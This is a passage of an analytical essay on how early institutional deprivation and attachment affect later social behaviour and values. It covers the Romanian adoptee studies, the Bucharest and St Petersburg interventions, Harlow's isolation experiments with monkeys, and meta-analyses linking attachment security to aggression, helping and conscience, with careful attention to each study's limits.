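Disinhibited social engagement is the lasting problem that most directly concerns what a person wants from other people. Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues found it in 35 percent of the long-deprived adults and 6 percent of the British adoptees (*Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, 2017). They relied mainly on parents' reports, for example that a son or daughter asked new acquaintances intrusive questions or told them too much. Interviewers who didn't know the adoptees' history of this behaviour saw signs of it in 41 percent of those whose parents had described it, and in about 1 percent of adoptees with little or no deprivation. Nearly half of the affected adults also described such difficulties in themselves. Among the long-deprived adoptees, 64 percent of those who had met the criteria at 15 still met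 them as adults.

In an orphanage, a child who approaches every adult may get more attention from the staff, so this disinhibited behaviour could begin as a sensible response to having no particular caregiver. It isn't simply a failure to form attachments, since 53 percent of the disinhibited children were securely attached to their adoptive parents at age 6, compared with 79 percent of the others. In adulthood, they felt as close to their parents as other adoptees did.

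Kennedy and colleagues call the adult behaviour "largely clinically benign", and mention that some of these adults had found work in sales, where openness is an advantage. The disinhibited adults were no less satisfied with their lives than the other adoptees. Of this group, 63 percent had serious difficulties with friendships, but so did 56 percent of the long-deprived adults who weren't disinhibited. The figure was 25 percent among those with little or no deprivation. But the disinhibited group had only 21 people, too few to rule out that the behaviour itself causes some trouble. People who trust strangers too readily can also be exploited, which a questionnaire on life satisfaction might not reveal.

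These adults still seem to want company, but they are less selective than usual about whom they approach and less restrained by other people's boundaries. Someone can behave this way without wanting to hurt strangers or not minding if they are hurt, so whether these adults care about the people they approach is a separate question.

### Are they callous?

Parents rated the young adults' callous-unemotional traits on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 72. Adoptees with little or no deprivation averaged 19.6. Long-deprived adoptees without disinhibited behaviour (lasting overfamiliarity) averaged 21.4, a difference that could easily be chance, but those with it averaged 32.8. So a long stay in an institution was associated with much more callousness mainly in adults who remained overfamiliar.

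Kennedy and colleagues suggest that callousness may belong to the same cluster of deprivation effects as the autistic-like features and inattention. The disinhibited adults also had many more of those problems, which makes their callousness scores hard to interpret. Some questionnaire items concern how hard a person works or how openly they show their feelings, so someone who can't concentrate and has an expressionless face could score fairly high without being indifferent to anyone's suffering.

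The adolescents' own ratings are also a reason for caution. Pasalich and colleagues recount that parents at the 15-year follow-up gave higher scores for callous–unemotional traits to long-deprived adolescents who had at least one of the four core problems, but the adolescents' self-ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, report only moderate agreement between parents and adolescents (a correlation of 0.57). They conclude that institutional deprivation can produce these traits, but the adolescents with high scores had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest.

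Only 7 of these 120 adolescents had conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of behaviour such as fighting, stealing and lying. Of the 22 whose parents rated them highest for callousness, 19 did not have conduct disorder, and Kumsta and colleagues rightly argue that callousness and antisocial behaviour can occur separately. The two may still be connected, since 3 of the 7 adolescents with conduct disorder were in the high-callousness group, compared with 19 of the 113 without it, but seven cases are too few to establish a link.

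In their early twenties, the long-deprived adoptees had more conduct problems than the British adoptees according to their parents' reports, but not their own. As with the ratings of callousness, either the parents or the adoptees could be biased. Rutter and colleagues found that conduct problems up to age 15 were most strongly linked to inattention and overactivity, so some of this behaviour may reflect poor self-control more than a lack of concern for others.

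### Trust and sharing

Some behaviour that looks uncaring may be unintentional and come from misjudging what other people think. *False belief and emotion understanding in post-institutionalized children* compared 40 children adopted from institutions with 40 adopted from foster care and 40 who lived with their birth parents. The children from institutions were worse than those who lived with their birth parents at recognising that someone else can believe something untrue, even after adjustment for verbal ability.

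Other formerly institutionalised children have played games with real stakes, though the adoptees in the English study don't appear to have. In *To trust or not to trust* (2017), 53 internationally adopted youths and 33 who had grown up in their birth families, aged about 13 on average, decided whether to share coins with a series of anonymous peers, who might return a larger number or keep everything. The participants also played a computer lottery with the same odds, which made it possible to separate distrust of people from dislike of risk.

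The non-adopted youths tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and kept sharing even after peers had let them down. The adopted youths, especially those adopted after their first birthday, tended to share less with peers than they put into the lottery, and quickly adjusted to how the peers behaved. The paper attributes this to a sensitive period for trust. But children adopted after their first birthday have usually also spent longer in an institution, so the difference could come from the length of their stay, or from adoption itself, since none of the comparison youths were adopted.

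Sharing in this game is partly a bet, because the player hopes to get more back. The adopted youths may have been less generous or just more careful with their money, and the paper suggests their decisions may have been more accurate. Early institutional care may make some children too trusting of strangers and others too wary. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different samples, and the same person could happily chat with a stranger but refuse to lend him money.

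Early adversity doesn't always make children share less. In *Getting less than their fair share* (Keil, Perren and Schlesier-Michel, 2018), maltreated children aged 9 to 16 contributed more than other children in a public goods game, where players contribute to a common pot that benefits the whole group. Keil and colleagues suggest that the maltreated children may have been trying to avoid hostility from people they had just met, so their extra giving may reflect fear as much as kindness. The study looked at maltreatment rather than life in an orphanage, where children may learn different lessons about other people.

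*Early adversity predicts adoptees' enduring emotional and behavioral problems in childhood* reports that adopted children in Britain who had spent more days in care showed slightly more prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing. An extra year in care was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher, less than half the difference between girls and boys. The adoptive parents supplied the ratings, and British care rarely resembles a Romanian orphanage of the 1980s.

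## Is the harm due to missing social contact or to general damage?

Children in Romania's orphanages were short of food, hygiene and toys as well as parental care. Anna lived almost entirely on cow's milk, and Genie spent most of her childhood tied up. If such children later seem cold or odd, the cause may be brain damage from hunger, infection or injury rather than a lack of affection. The Bucharest trial can't separate these causes. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the foster families presumably provided better food and more to do as well as affection.

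Each possible cause of the harm makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it explains the harm |
|---|---|
| Lack of care and company | Well-fed children still develop badly, and improve when only their care changes |
| Hunger and illness | Children who stay well fed and healthy do nearly as well as others |
| Monotony | Toys, sights and exercise help about as much as people do |
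| Stress | Frightened children do badly even when they have company |
| Selective abandonment | Moving some children to families at random makes little difference |

These causes overlap, because a baby nobody picks up is probably bored and frightened too, and may eat less. To separate them, researchers need a setting that provides food and medical care but no company. The American psychologist Harry Harlow created one with rhesus monkeys.

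### Monkeys with enough to eat

In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) describes giving infant monkeys artificial mothers, some of bare wire and some covered in cloth. When a mechanical teddy bear marched towards them beating a drum, the monkeys overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, even if their milk had always come from the wire one. Feeding had not determined where they went for comfort, although many researchers in the 1950s assumed that a baby needs its mother only for food, according to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*.

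Harlow's laboratory also raised monkeys in total isolation from a few hours after birth, unable to see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. Teaching notes from Columbia University describe these animals as physically healthy. When monkeys isolated for three months were suddenly given company, one or two were so shocked that they stopped eating and died, but the survivors were playing normally within about a month.

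Six months alone did far more harm. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) reports that these monkeys explored, approached others and played much less than normal monkeys of the same age, and that the normal monkeys often attacked them. Over eight months of daily sessions they learned to play a little, but only with each other. Monkeys that had spent twelve months alone recovered even less, and the researchers ended their sessions after ten weeks because the normal yearlings were attacking them savagely.

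Hunger can't explain these results, and neither can selective abandonment, since the researchers decided which infants grew up alone. Monotony is harder to rule out because an isolation chamber is extremely dull. But monkeys kept in wire cages, where they could see and hear others but not touch them, also developed abnormally, and some injured themselves. Harlow and Suomi add that nonsocial remedies, such as showing slides to monkeys in isolation, worked less well than company. Isolation that began after 18 months did not have these effects. Older monkeys can presumably be bored and frightened too, so infants probably need company to develop normally, although they may also cope with fear less well than older monkeys do.

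### Younger monkeys as therapists

University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* recounts that Harlow and his colleagues once thought isolation lasting more than 90 days did irreversible damage. Harlow and Suomi then found a treatment that worked. They reasoned that normal monkeys of the same age as the isolated ones had been poor companions because they were aggressive. Three-month-olds still cling a great deal and pose no threat, so Harlow and Suomi paired four normal females of that age with four males that had spent six months in isolation.

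At first the males huddled in a corner and the younger monkeys clung to them. In the home cages, the males began clinging back within a week and joined in play within two weeks. By age one, they explored, moved about and played almost as much as their companions, and they had nearly stopped rocking and clutching themselves. Harlow and Suomi call the recovery essentially complete.

Young male monkeys normally wrestle, while young females mostly chase each other. These females played only chasing games, yet by the final sessions the males were mostly wrestling. The males had needed company for their play to develop, but they hadn't copied its form from the females. The calls that ducklings hear in the egg seem to work in a similar way.

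The experiment included only four males, had no untreated isolates for comparison, and measured recovery in the company of the same therapists. It doesn't show how the males behaved as adults. But lasting general brain damage would be unlikely to clear up after six months of play, so the males had probably kept their motivation to seek company. Other isolates had received heated cloth dummies instead. The dummies calmed them enough to play clumsily with each other, but they made no marked progress over the next six months, so a responsive companion seems to provide something that a soft object can't.

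In the monkey research, the closest evidence on concern for others comes from observations of mothers. Most females that had grown up in isolation ignored or attacked their first baby, and some killed it. The surviving babies kept trying to cling, and from the fourth month those that succeeded were punished less than the babies of normal mothers. Many of these females had more babies. Those that had come to accept their first baby were adequate or good mothers to the later ones, but most of those that had rejected it for six months went on to reject others. The babies may have brought out maternal care that isolation had suppressed, or they may have succeeded mainly with mothers that had been less damaged by isolation.

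### An orphanage with enough food

*Research Practice and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* distinguishes "globally depriving" institutions, such as the Romanian orphanages of the 1990s, from "psychosocially depriving" ones, where food, medicine, hygiene and toys are acceptable but children lack warm and stable care. The baby homes of St Petersburg, which took children up to age four, were psychosocially depriving.

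Groark, McCall and colleagues describe what this meant in practice in *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*. A child could have 60 to 100 caregivers in two years. During three hours of observation, staff spent 2.3 minutes responding to what babies under three months did. They left crying unanswered for 10 to 12 minutes. Staff kept their distance partly because they expected to lose the children and wanted to avoid the pain. Some older children were indiscriminately friendly to strangers, which shows that this behaviour can develop without hunger.

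The researchers trained the staff of one home to be warmer and more responsive. In a second home, they gave the same training and also made the care more stable. They divided groups of 12 to 14 children in half, gave each half two main caregivers, and stopped moving children to new staff as they grew. One of the two caregivers was there for nearly all of the children's waking hours. A third home carried on as before.

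*Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) followed 285 children in the three homes. For infants who had never lived with a family, the table shows how much faster scores rose in the two changed homes than in the unchanged one. On this scale, 15 points is one standard deviation.

| Extra points gained per month | Social skills | Communication | Thinking |
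|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Training and stable caregivers | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

Infants in both changed homes had started about 15 points behind on social skills. Low scores tend to rise on retesting, but this effect would at most have closed the gap. At 5.3 points a month, infants with stable caregivers would catch up in about three months and be 15 points ahead in less than six.

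However, there were only three homes. *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional and Relationship Experience on the Development* notes that the researchers did not assign them at random, so a better director or a more willing staff could explain part of the difference. The training also covered feeding, and a baby may eat more when an adult takes time over the meal, even if the food stayed the same.

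Hawk and colleagues conclude that responsive care matters more for thinking, while stable care matters more for social development. The evidence for this distinction is weak. Staff in the home with stable caregivers were also more responsive than staff in the home that received only training, so stability was not the only difference between the homes. Children's gains in thinking also did not differ significantly between the two homes.

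*Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* reviews similar projects and reports that training caregivers can improve social, intellectual and physical development. One of those projects also improved the children's food and medical care, so its results can't separate the effects of better caregiving from those of better health.

### Is a small child a hungry child?

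Low weight is an unreliable sign of hunger, because poor care can itself slow growth. So even if underweight children do worst, hunger may not be the cause. Children in the changed St Petersburg homes grew better although their diet had not improved. *Case report* describes similar changes in institutions in Kazakhstan, which were also associated with better growth, especially in children who entered the improved wards in their first year.

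Memory Key's *infant environment* reports that after 12 months, all the children sent to foster families in the Bucharest trial were within the normal range for height, and 90 percent were within it for weight. Children with more sensitive and affectionate caregivers caught up more. The children's heads did not grow as rapidly. The foster parents may also have fed the children better, so the effects of affection and food can't be distinguished in this trial.

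In 2008 the English and Romanian Adoptees team compared children who had been badly underweight when they arrived in Britain with children who had not. Among those who had spent more than six months in institutions, even children closer to normal weight tended to have smaller heads, lower IQs and more psychological problems, so severe underweight was not necessary for a poor outcome. The comparison does not rule out every effect of diet, because a child of normal weight can still have lacked iron or iodine.

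Brain scans show that the physical effects last into adulthood. In 2020 Nuria Mackes and colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6 percent smaller on average, and their volume was about 3 cubic centimetres lower for each extra month of deprivation. Smaller brains were associated with lower IQ and with more inattention and overactivity. Brain size alone doesn't show whether hunger, illness or neglect was responsible.

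Some of the difference may even date from before birth, since Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found that low birthweight was almost three times as common among the long-deprived adoptees as among the British ones. But their results on symptoms fit poorly with a single general injury. Low IQ had mostly faded by adulthood while overfamiliarity with strangers persisted, and if one injury had caused both, they would more likely have faded or persisted together.

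### When lack of care impairs learning

Lack of care may itself impair learning in general. In *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, children from the Bucharest trial, aged about 12, played a game in which they pressed a key to break open cartoon piñatas worth zero, one, two or four stars, which counted towards a $10 prize. Foster children became more accurate when a piñata was worth more stars, and improved as much as children who had never lived in an institution. Children in care as usual improved less.

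In another task, the children pressed buttons to match numbers on a screen. Sometimes the numbers followed a hidden ten-step pattern. Children from the community learned the pattern best, followed by foster children and then children in care as usual.

A likely explanation is that babies learn about cause and effect largely from the people who look after them. When a baby in a family cries, someone comes, and when she smiles, someone smiles back. Where crying goes unanswered for ten minutes, a baby has far less chance to learn that her actions have effects.

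This could affect values even if the social instincts are intact. In the simple model from the beginning, a girl comes to value sharing because her father smiles when she shares. If she is slow to connect sharing with the smile, she may take much longer to come to value it, however much she wants him to smile. An observer could mistake her for a child who doesn't care what her father thinks.

The paper also argues that weaker pattern learning helps explain the children's trouble with other children. The evidence for this is much less convincing. Teachers rated the foster group's relationships with peers at 3.23 out of 4 and the care-as-usual group's at 3.22, so foster care improved pattern learning without visibly improving friendships. Perhaps better learning did help, but something else cancelled the benefit. However, the researchers measured learning and friendships at the same age, and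 the correlation between them could have other causes. Random assignment supports the claim that foster care improved learning, but it doesn't show that better learning led to better friendships.

### Deprivation, threat and stress

Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan, who both worked on the learning study, proposed a broader model that separates deprivation from threat. Deprivation means missing input, such as conversation or an adult's response. They expect it mainly to affect language, planning and other kinds of thinking, partly because the brain discards connections it doesn't use. Threat means harm or the danger of it, as when a parent hits a child. They expect it mainly to affect how people learn fear and react to emotion. If they are right, a neglected child and a beaten child may both do badly at school or with friends, but for different reasons.

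The psychologists Karen Smith and Seth Pollak object that there is little evidence that the brain sorts experience into deprivation and threat. Neglect and violence often occur together, and the same event can involve both. They would pay more attention to how a child experiences events, including whether the events are predictable, whether the child can control them, and whether someone is there to help. Defenders of the model reply that deprivation and threat are matters of degree, so a child can experience a great deal of both.

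That reply works for children who are both neglected and beaten, but less well for babies, because an infant left alone can't feed or protect itself. Being alone therefore deprives a baby of input and also puts it in danger, and none of the orphanage studies can separate the two. The distinction is more useful for older children, who can be ignored but safe.

Lack of early care may also change how people respond to later stress. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019), in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, counted stressful events in the lives of the Bucharest children at 12 and measured externalising problems, which include aggression and rule-breaking, at 16. They adjusted for problems already present at 12. Each additional event outside a child's control, such as the death of a relative, was associated with 0.32 standard deviations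 more problems in the care-as-usual group, but only 0.05 in the foster group.

These estimates are rough because each group had only about 50 teenagers, and their uncertainty ranges overlap (0.10 to 0.54 for care as usual, and −0.10 to 0.20 for foster care). But in a separate analysis, uncontrollable events were also more strongly linked to later problems in children who had spent more of their lives in institutions. Events that the teenagers could partly control, such as getting into trouble with the law, were not clearly linked to later problems in either group, which fits Smith and Pollak's emphasis on control.

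Wade and colleagues found no such effect on anxiety and depression. That may be why the English study of Romanian adoptees got inconclusive results when it tested whether stress explained those two problems.

A boy who starts fights after his grandmother dies may be mostly overwhelmed, even if he seems not to care about other people. So bad behaviour in children who have been through so much hardship is weak evidence about their values, unless researchers also know how they behave when life is calm.

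### Can low intelligence explain indifference?

Many people with low intelligence from other causes are not cold, which suggests that deprivation does not make people cold simply by lowering their intelligence. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, usually have a mild or moderate intellectual disability and are unusually friendly and eager for company. Connie Kasari and colleagues found that children with Down syndrome offered more comfort to a distressed adult than the other children they tested, although they were less likely to report sharing the feelings of characters in stories. Anna, who at ten had the abilities of a much younger child, reportedly tried to help her classmates.

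Evidence from the Romanian adoptees supports the same conclusion. The long-deprived adults who were still overfamiliar with strangers had an average IQ only five points below that of the others, which is very unlikely to explain their much higher callousness ratings. Their inattention and autistic-like features might explain more of the difference in callousness.

People with Williams syndrome are eager for company, but that isn't the same as concern for others, and they often approach strangers as freely as some children from orphanages do. Their case shows that low intelligence alone isn't enough to cause indifference. Deprivation could still harm intelligence and social motives separately.

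### Which outcomes look specific to missing care?

The evidence that missing social contact causes the harm is strongest for overfamiliarity with strangers. It occurs in orphanages where children have enough to eat, foster care reduced it in a randomised trial, and it lasted longer than low IQ among the Romanian adoptees. Problems with play and contact also seem to come from missing social contact, at least in monkeys, because isolation caused them in healthy animals and company largely cured them.

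Small heads, low IQ and inattention are less specific to missing social contact. Better care improves thinking even when the food stays the same, so neglect probably contributes to low IQ. But hunger, illness and a difficult pregnancy can do similar damage. Aggression in adolescence may depend as much on later stress as on what a child cares about.

Callousness matters most for values, but it is the hardest harm to attribute to either missing social contact or general damage. The Bucharest trial makes it fairly likely that family care reduced callousness in some boys, but those boys also got everything else that came with a family. The St Petersburg project changed care without changing the food, but it tracked mostly babies, who were too young for anyone to measure their guilt or concern for others.

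## Do early attachments predict how people later treat others?

Children in orphanages often lack a lasting bond with anyone. Nearly every child in a family has such a bond, but some children get more comfort from it than others. According to attachment theory, these early differences affect how people get on with others throughout their lives. If so, they could be one way ordinary upbringing shapes values.

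### From young thieves to a theory

In 1944, John Bowlby published a comparison of 44 children who had stolen with 44 who had not, all patients at the London child guidance clinic where he worked in the late 1930s. He judged 14 of the thieves to be "affectionless", meaning they seemed to feel no warmth for anyone and no shame. Twelve of those 14 had spent a long time apart from their mother or foster mother in their first five years, compared with 5 of the other 30 thieves and 2 of the 44 children who hadn't stolen.

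Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the study had faults. Bowlby himself decided which children were affectionless, already knowing their histories. He relied on what families remembered from years earlier. Some separations involved long hospital stays or a series of foster homes, so the children may have suffered from never having a stable caregiver rather than from losing one. Bowlby also started with children who were already in trouble. The same 12 could have turned up at the clinic whether London had 20 separated children or 2,000, so the study can't show how often separation makes a child affectionless. In a 1956 report on 60 children who had stayed in a tuberculosis sanatorium before the age of four, he and his colleagues conceded that it was a mistake to say such children commonly become affectionless.

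In Bowlby's later, less dramatic theory, a frightened or tired baby seeks out a caregiver and learns from many such occasions whether anyone will help. In *The Significance of Insecure Attachment and Disorganization*, Fearon, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues describe the result as an "internal working model", a set of expectations about whether other people are available and whether one is worth caring for. The child carries these expectations into friendships and later into romantic relationships, revising them along the way.

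What a child expects of other people is different from what she values. A girl who expects others to let her down may avoid them, or hit them before they can hit her, and still care when somebody gets hurt. Attachment theorists therefore also need to explain how trust leads to concern for others. Fearon and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that children copy a kind parent and that they take in moral rules more readily from someone they trust.

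### Twenty minutes in a strange room

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, observed Ganda mothers and babies in Uganda and later devised a laboratory test called the Strange Situation. Babies usually take it between 12 and 18 months. Each episode after the first lasts about three minutes, and researchers cut a separation short if the baby becomes too upset.

| Episode | What happens |
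|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher shows the mother and baby into an unfamiliar room with toys, then leaves |
| 2 | The mother sits nearby while the baby explores |
| 3 | A stranger comes in, talks to the mother and then approaches the baby |
| 4 | The mother leaves the baby with the stranger |
| 5 | The mother returns and the stranger leaves |
| 6 | The mother leaves again, so the baby is alone |
| 7 | The stranger returns and offers comfort |
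| 8 | The mother returns and the stranger leaves |

Observers pay most attention to the two reunions. A secure baby may cry hard when the mother leaves, but goes to her when she returns, calms down and starts playing again. An avoidant baby ignores her. A resistant baby wants to be close to her but isn't soothed, and may push her away. Mary Main and her colleagues later added a fourth category, disorganised, for babies who show brief, contradictory behaviour such as freezing halfway to the mother.

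Babies' results on the attachment test are not very stable. In one American study, babies took the test at 12 and 18 months, and the two results had a correlation of only 0.34. Either attachments change a good deal in six months or a single test measures them poorly, and either would make it harder to predict anything from one test.

### Aggression and rule-breaking

Fearon and colleagues combined 69 samples, with 5,947 children aged 12 or under, and found that insecurely attached children were more aggressive and disobedient than secure children by 0.31 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one secure and one insecure child at random, the insecure child will have more behaviour problems about 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In studies that used the Strange Situation, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations, which lowers the figure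 to 55 percent.

Samples made up only of girls showed no link. The gap was larger than average (0.58) in the seven studies where researchers watched the children's behaviour instead of asking parents or teachers. Disorganised children initially appeared to have the most problems, but their gap fell from 0.34 to 0.18 when Fearon and colleagues corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished. According to *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma*, a later meta-analysis that pooled the records of individual children found no overall difference in behaviour problems between secure and insecure children, only a higher risk with disorganised attachment.

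It is also unclear whether the link lasts. Fearon and colleagues found that it grew stronger with age in studies using the Strange Situation, but *Parent and child gender effects* cites two other meta-analyses in which it weakened.

Small samples are part of the problem. *Attachment in the Early Life Course* (Groh, Fearon and colleagues, 2017) reports that half of the studies of behaviour problems had 51 children or fewer, and that a study of that size has only about a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one. A researcher with a small sample and many possible measures can also find a link by chance. To address this, Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, published their plan of analysis in advance and applied it to two of the largest studies. One followed 220 children of poor mothers in Minneapolis,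 some of them until age 39. The other, run by the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), followed 1,191 children to age 18.

In both studies, correlations between security and behaviour problems were 0.08 or weaker after adjustment for sex, ethnicity, mother's education and family income or occupation, so security accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences between children in these problems. Security was more strongly related to the Minneapolis children's scores on tests of school skills (0.25 after adjustment), which is odd if security mainly affects how people treat each other.

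The mother's behaviour was a better predictor than the child's attachment. Observers had rated how sensitively each mother responded to her child on four occasions over the child's first three or four years. Those ratings correlated with behaviour problems at up to 0.29 in Minneapolis and up to 0.34 in the NICHD study. However, Nivison and colleagues had not yet adjusted these figures for family background, and four observations are bound to be more reliable than one or two. When they averaged three measures of attachment in the NICHD study instead of using one, the size of the correlation with teachers' reports of behaviour problems also rose, from 0.05 to 0.21. So the early relationship probably matters more than a single Strange Situation shows, though still not very much.

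### Helping and conscience

Helping and sharing are closer to values than behaviour problems are. Deneault, Hammond and Madigan (2022), in *A meta-analysis of child-parent attachment in early childhood and prosociality*, found a correlation of 0.19 between helpful behaviour and security with the mother in 35 studies of 4,611 children. For fathers it was 0.11, from only six studies. With a correlation of 0.19, about 56 percent of the more secure half of children would be in the more helpful half, compared with 44 percent of the less secure half. The difference is real but too small to show which children in a classroom are kind. The cause may also run the other way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, note that empathy may itself improve attachment. A warm, responsive toddler is also easier to respond to.

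The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied conscience more directly. In some of her experiments, a small child could win a prize only by cheating, and an adult left the room. In others, an adult handed the child a treasured object rigged to fall apart, and observers recorded how the child reacted to apparently breaking it.

Kochanska found that the effect of parenting depends on the child's temperament. She assessed 103 children at the age of two or three and tested most of them again at four and five. Among children who had been fearful as toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. A fearful child presumably feels uneasy enough after a mild rebuke to remember it. Gentle discipline made little difference for fearless children, but those with a secure attachment and a responsive mother developed a stronger conscience. They may have behaved well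 to please her rather than out of fear.

Her later work suggests that attachment changes how a family handles conflict. In two groups of about a hundred families each, security in infancy had few lasting effects by itself. But when an insecure child was also quick to anger, the parents tended to resort to force, and the child then broke more rules. If this pattern occurs only in some families, a study that averages across all of them would find only a weak link between attachment and later behavior.

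*Children's conscience and self-regulation* describes early conscience as an eager willingness to go along with what parents teach. If a secure bond mainly produces that willingness, it affects how readily children adopt their parents' values, but the parents still determine what those values are. A boy who adores his father may learn from him to be honest, or that it's fine to cheat anyone outside the family. This would fit the simple model in which children come to value whatever wins them approval.

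### What remains at thirty

The best recent evidence on adults comes from the NICHD study. In *A Prospective Longitudinal Study*, Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) asked 705 of its participants, at an average age of 28.6, about attachment anxiety (worrying that someone will leave) and attachment avoidance (not wanting to open up or depend on anyone). Participants answered both in general and about their mother, father, partner and best friend.

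The quality of the early relationship with the mother predicted anxiety and avoidance in nearly every relationship, but typically explained only about 3 percent of the differences between adults. Friendships explained 2 percent of the differences in general anxiety, 9 percent in general avoidance, and up to 11 percent in avoidance with partners and best friends. Early relationships with fathers predicted little.

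These results don't show that friends matter three times as much as mothers, because the two were measured differently. Participants rated their own friendships, from about the age of eight to 18, and later rated their own attachments, so a gloomy person could have rated both poorly. Much of the evidence about mothers came from observers or from the mothers themselves, beginning in infancy. When participants rated their mothers' warmth and hostility in adolescence, those ratings also explained more, on average about 6 percent of the variation in attachment to people other than the mother. All these outcomes concern how safe people feel with others, which may differ from how they treat them, since a man who hates to depend on his wife may still look after her devotedly when she is ill.

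### Does the bond cause the behaviour?

Even these modest links may not be causal. An irritable mother might respond harshly to her baby and also pass on genes that make the child irritable. Twin studies can test part of this. In 2003 Caroline Bokhorst and colleagues studied 157 pairs of infant twins and found that genes had a negligible influence on whether a baby was securely attached, while the environment the twins shared accounted for 52 percent of the differences. Bowlby would have expected this, since both twins have the same mother.

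The results are different in adolescence. When Pasco Fearon and colleagues interviewed 551 pairs of 15-year-old twins about their parents, genes accounted for about 40 percent of the differences in how securely attached they were, and the shared environment for almost none. Young children are tested by watching how they react to a reunion with their mother, so the two methods may not measure the same thing. If they do, the effect of the early home on attachment has largely faded by 15, perhaps because teenagers' own personalities increasingly affect how their parents treat them.

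The infant result doesn't completely rule out a genetic explanation for later behaviour. If the irritable mother is harsh with both twins, her harshness counts as shared environment, even though it comes partly from her genes, some of which the twins have inherited. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate genes from environment either, because it included only one child per family.

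The child's temperament also affects the parent, as Kochanska's angry toddlers show, but it doesn't seem to determine security. Groh and colleagues found that secure babies were only 0.13 standard deviations less prone to negative emotion, a difference due mostly to resistant babies. They find it harder to dismiss the possibility that early security predicts later behaviour only because good care continued. A mother who is patient with a one-year-old is usually still patient when the child is seven.

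Sensitive care and secure attachment go together, with a correlation of 0.25 across 22,914 pairs of children and caregivers in a meta-analysis by Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024). Experiments with programmes that coach parents to notice and answer a baby's signals test whether sensitive care causes security. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* reports average gains in security of 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations in two early meta-analyses, with better results from short programmes focused on behaviour. In the second, by Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, programmes that raised sensitivity more also tended to raise security more. This is fairly good evidence that care affects attachment.

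Testing whether attachment then affects behaviour is much harder. If a programme raised security by 0.20 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.15 between security and good behaviour were entirely causal, behaviour would improve by 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 35,000 children to detect so small a change reliably. If a programme of ordinary size does make children kinder, it probably does so partly through something other than attachment, such as better discipline.

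### Is one style of care the norm?

Critics object that the theory treats the habits of Western middle-class families as the standard for everyone. In many societies several relatives share in caring for a baby, and not all parents want a child who explores boldly and protests when left. Babies in different places may also experience the Strange Situation differently. In one early study in northern Germany, about half of the babies were avoidant, perhaps because their mothers encouraged independence. In a study in Sapporo, Japan, none were avoidant but about a third were resistant. Those babies had hardly ever been apart from their mothers, so a short separation may have terrified them.

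The objection matters in practice because courts and social workers use the theory to decide where children should live. *Attachment Theory*, an article on child protection, calls the theory a barrier for Indigenous children. If an assessor looks for one main caregiver, a child with a close network of aunts and grandparents can appear to lack a proper bond.

Defenders reply that Ainsworth began her work in Uganda, and that a 1988 review of eight countries found more variation within countries than between them. Dolan (2025), in *New research supports the universality of maternal sensitivity in shaping child attachment*, describes a nine-year study of more than 350 mothers and children in Nanjing, China. Children who had more sensitive mothers in infancy tended to have more secure ideas about attachment at age ten.

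That counters the claim that sensitivity matters only in the West. It doesn't show that children in every culture need the same kind of care, or that an avoidant child has worse values than a secure one. The German babies may simply have been learning self-reliance, which their parents considered a virtue.

### An insecure attachment or none

Almost all of these studies compare children who have an attachment figure. An insecurely attached baby has still adapted to a particular person, even if that person is unreliable or harsh. Bowlby and Ainsworth assumed that a baby would attach even to an abusive caregiver, but the Bucharest trial found children who hadn't attached to anyone.

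*The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017) describes how the team tested the institutionalised infants in the Strange Situation before assigning any of them to foster care. Staff chose each child's favourite caregiver for the test, or someone who knew the child well if there was no favourite. Coders who didn't know where the children lived then rated, from 1 to 5, how fully each had formed an attachment. Every infant in the comparison group from ordinary families scored 5, but only 3 percent of those in institutions did. In the other institutionalised infants, attachment behaviour was absent, incomplete or abnormal. We therefore can't infer much from the weak effects of insecurity about what happens to a child with no attachment at all.

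Most of these infants could still form a bond. At 42 months, 49 percent of the children assigned to foster care were securely attached, compared with 17.5 percent of those in care as usual. Children who had joined their foster family before age two were more likely to be secure. But forming an attachment may not fix every problem, since before the trial began, children's overfamiliarity with strangers was unrelated to how fully they had formed an attachment.

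Fox and colleagues also report that boys in the trial who were securely attached at 42 months had fewer callous-unemotional traits at age 12. In the study of ordinary mothers described earlier, security was unrelated to callousness. The results may differ because the Bucharest trial probably compared some boys who had a dependable caregiver with others who had never had one, while nearly every child in the other study had a mother to turn to.

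## Can children develop normal values without being raised mainly by their parents?

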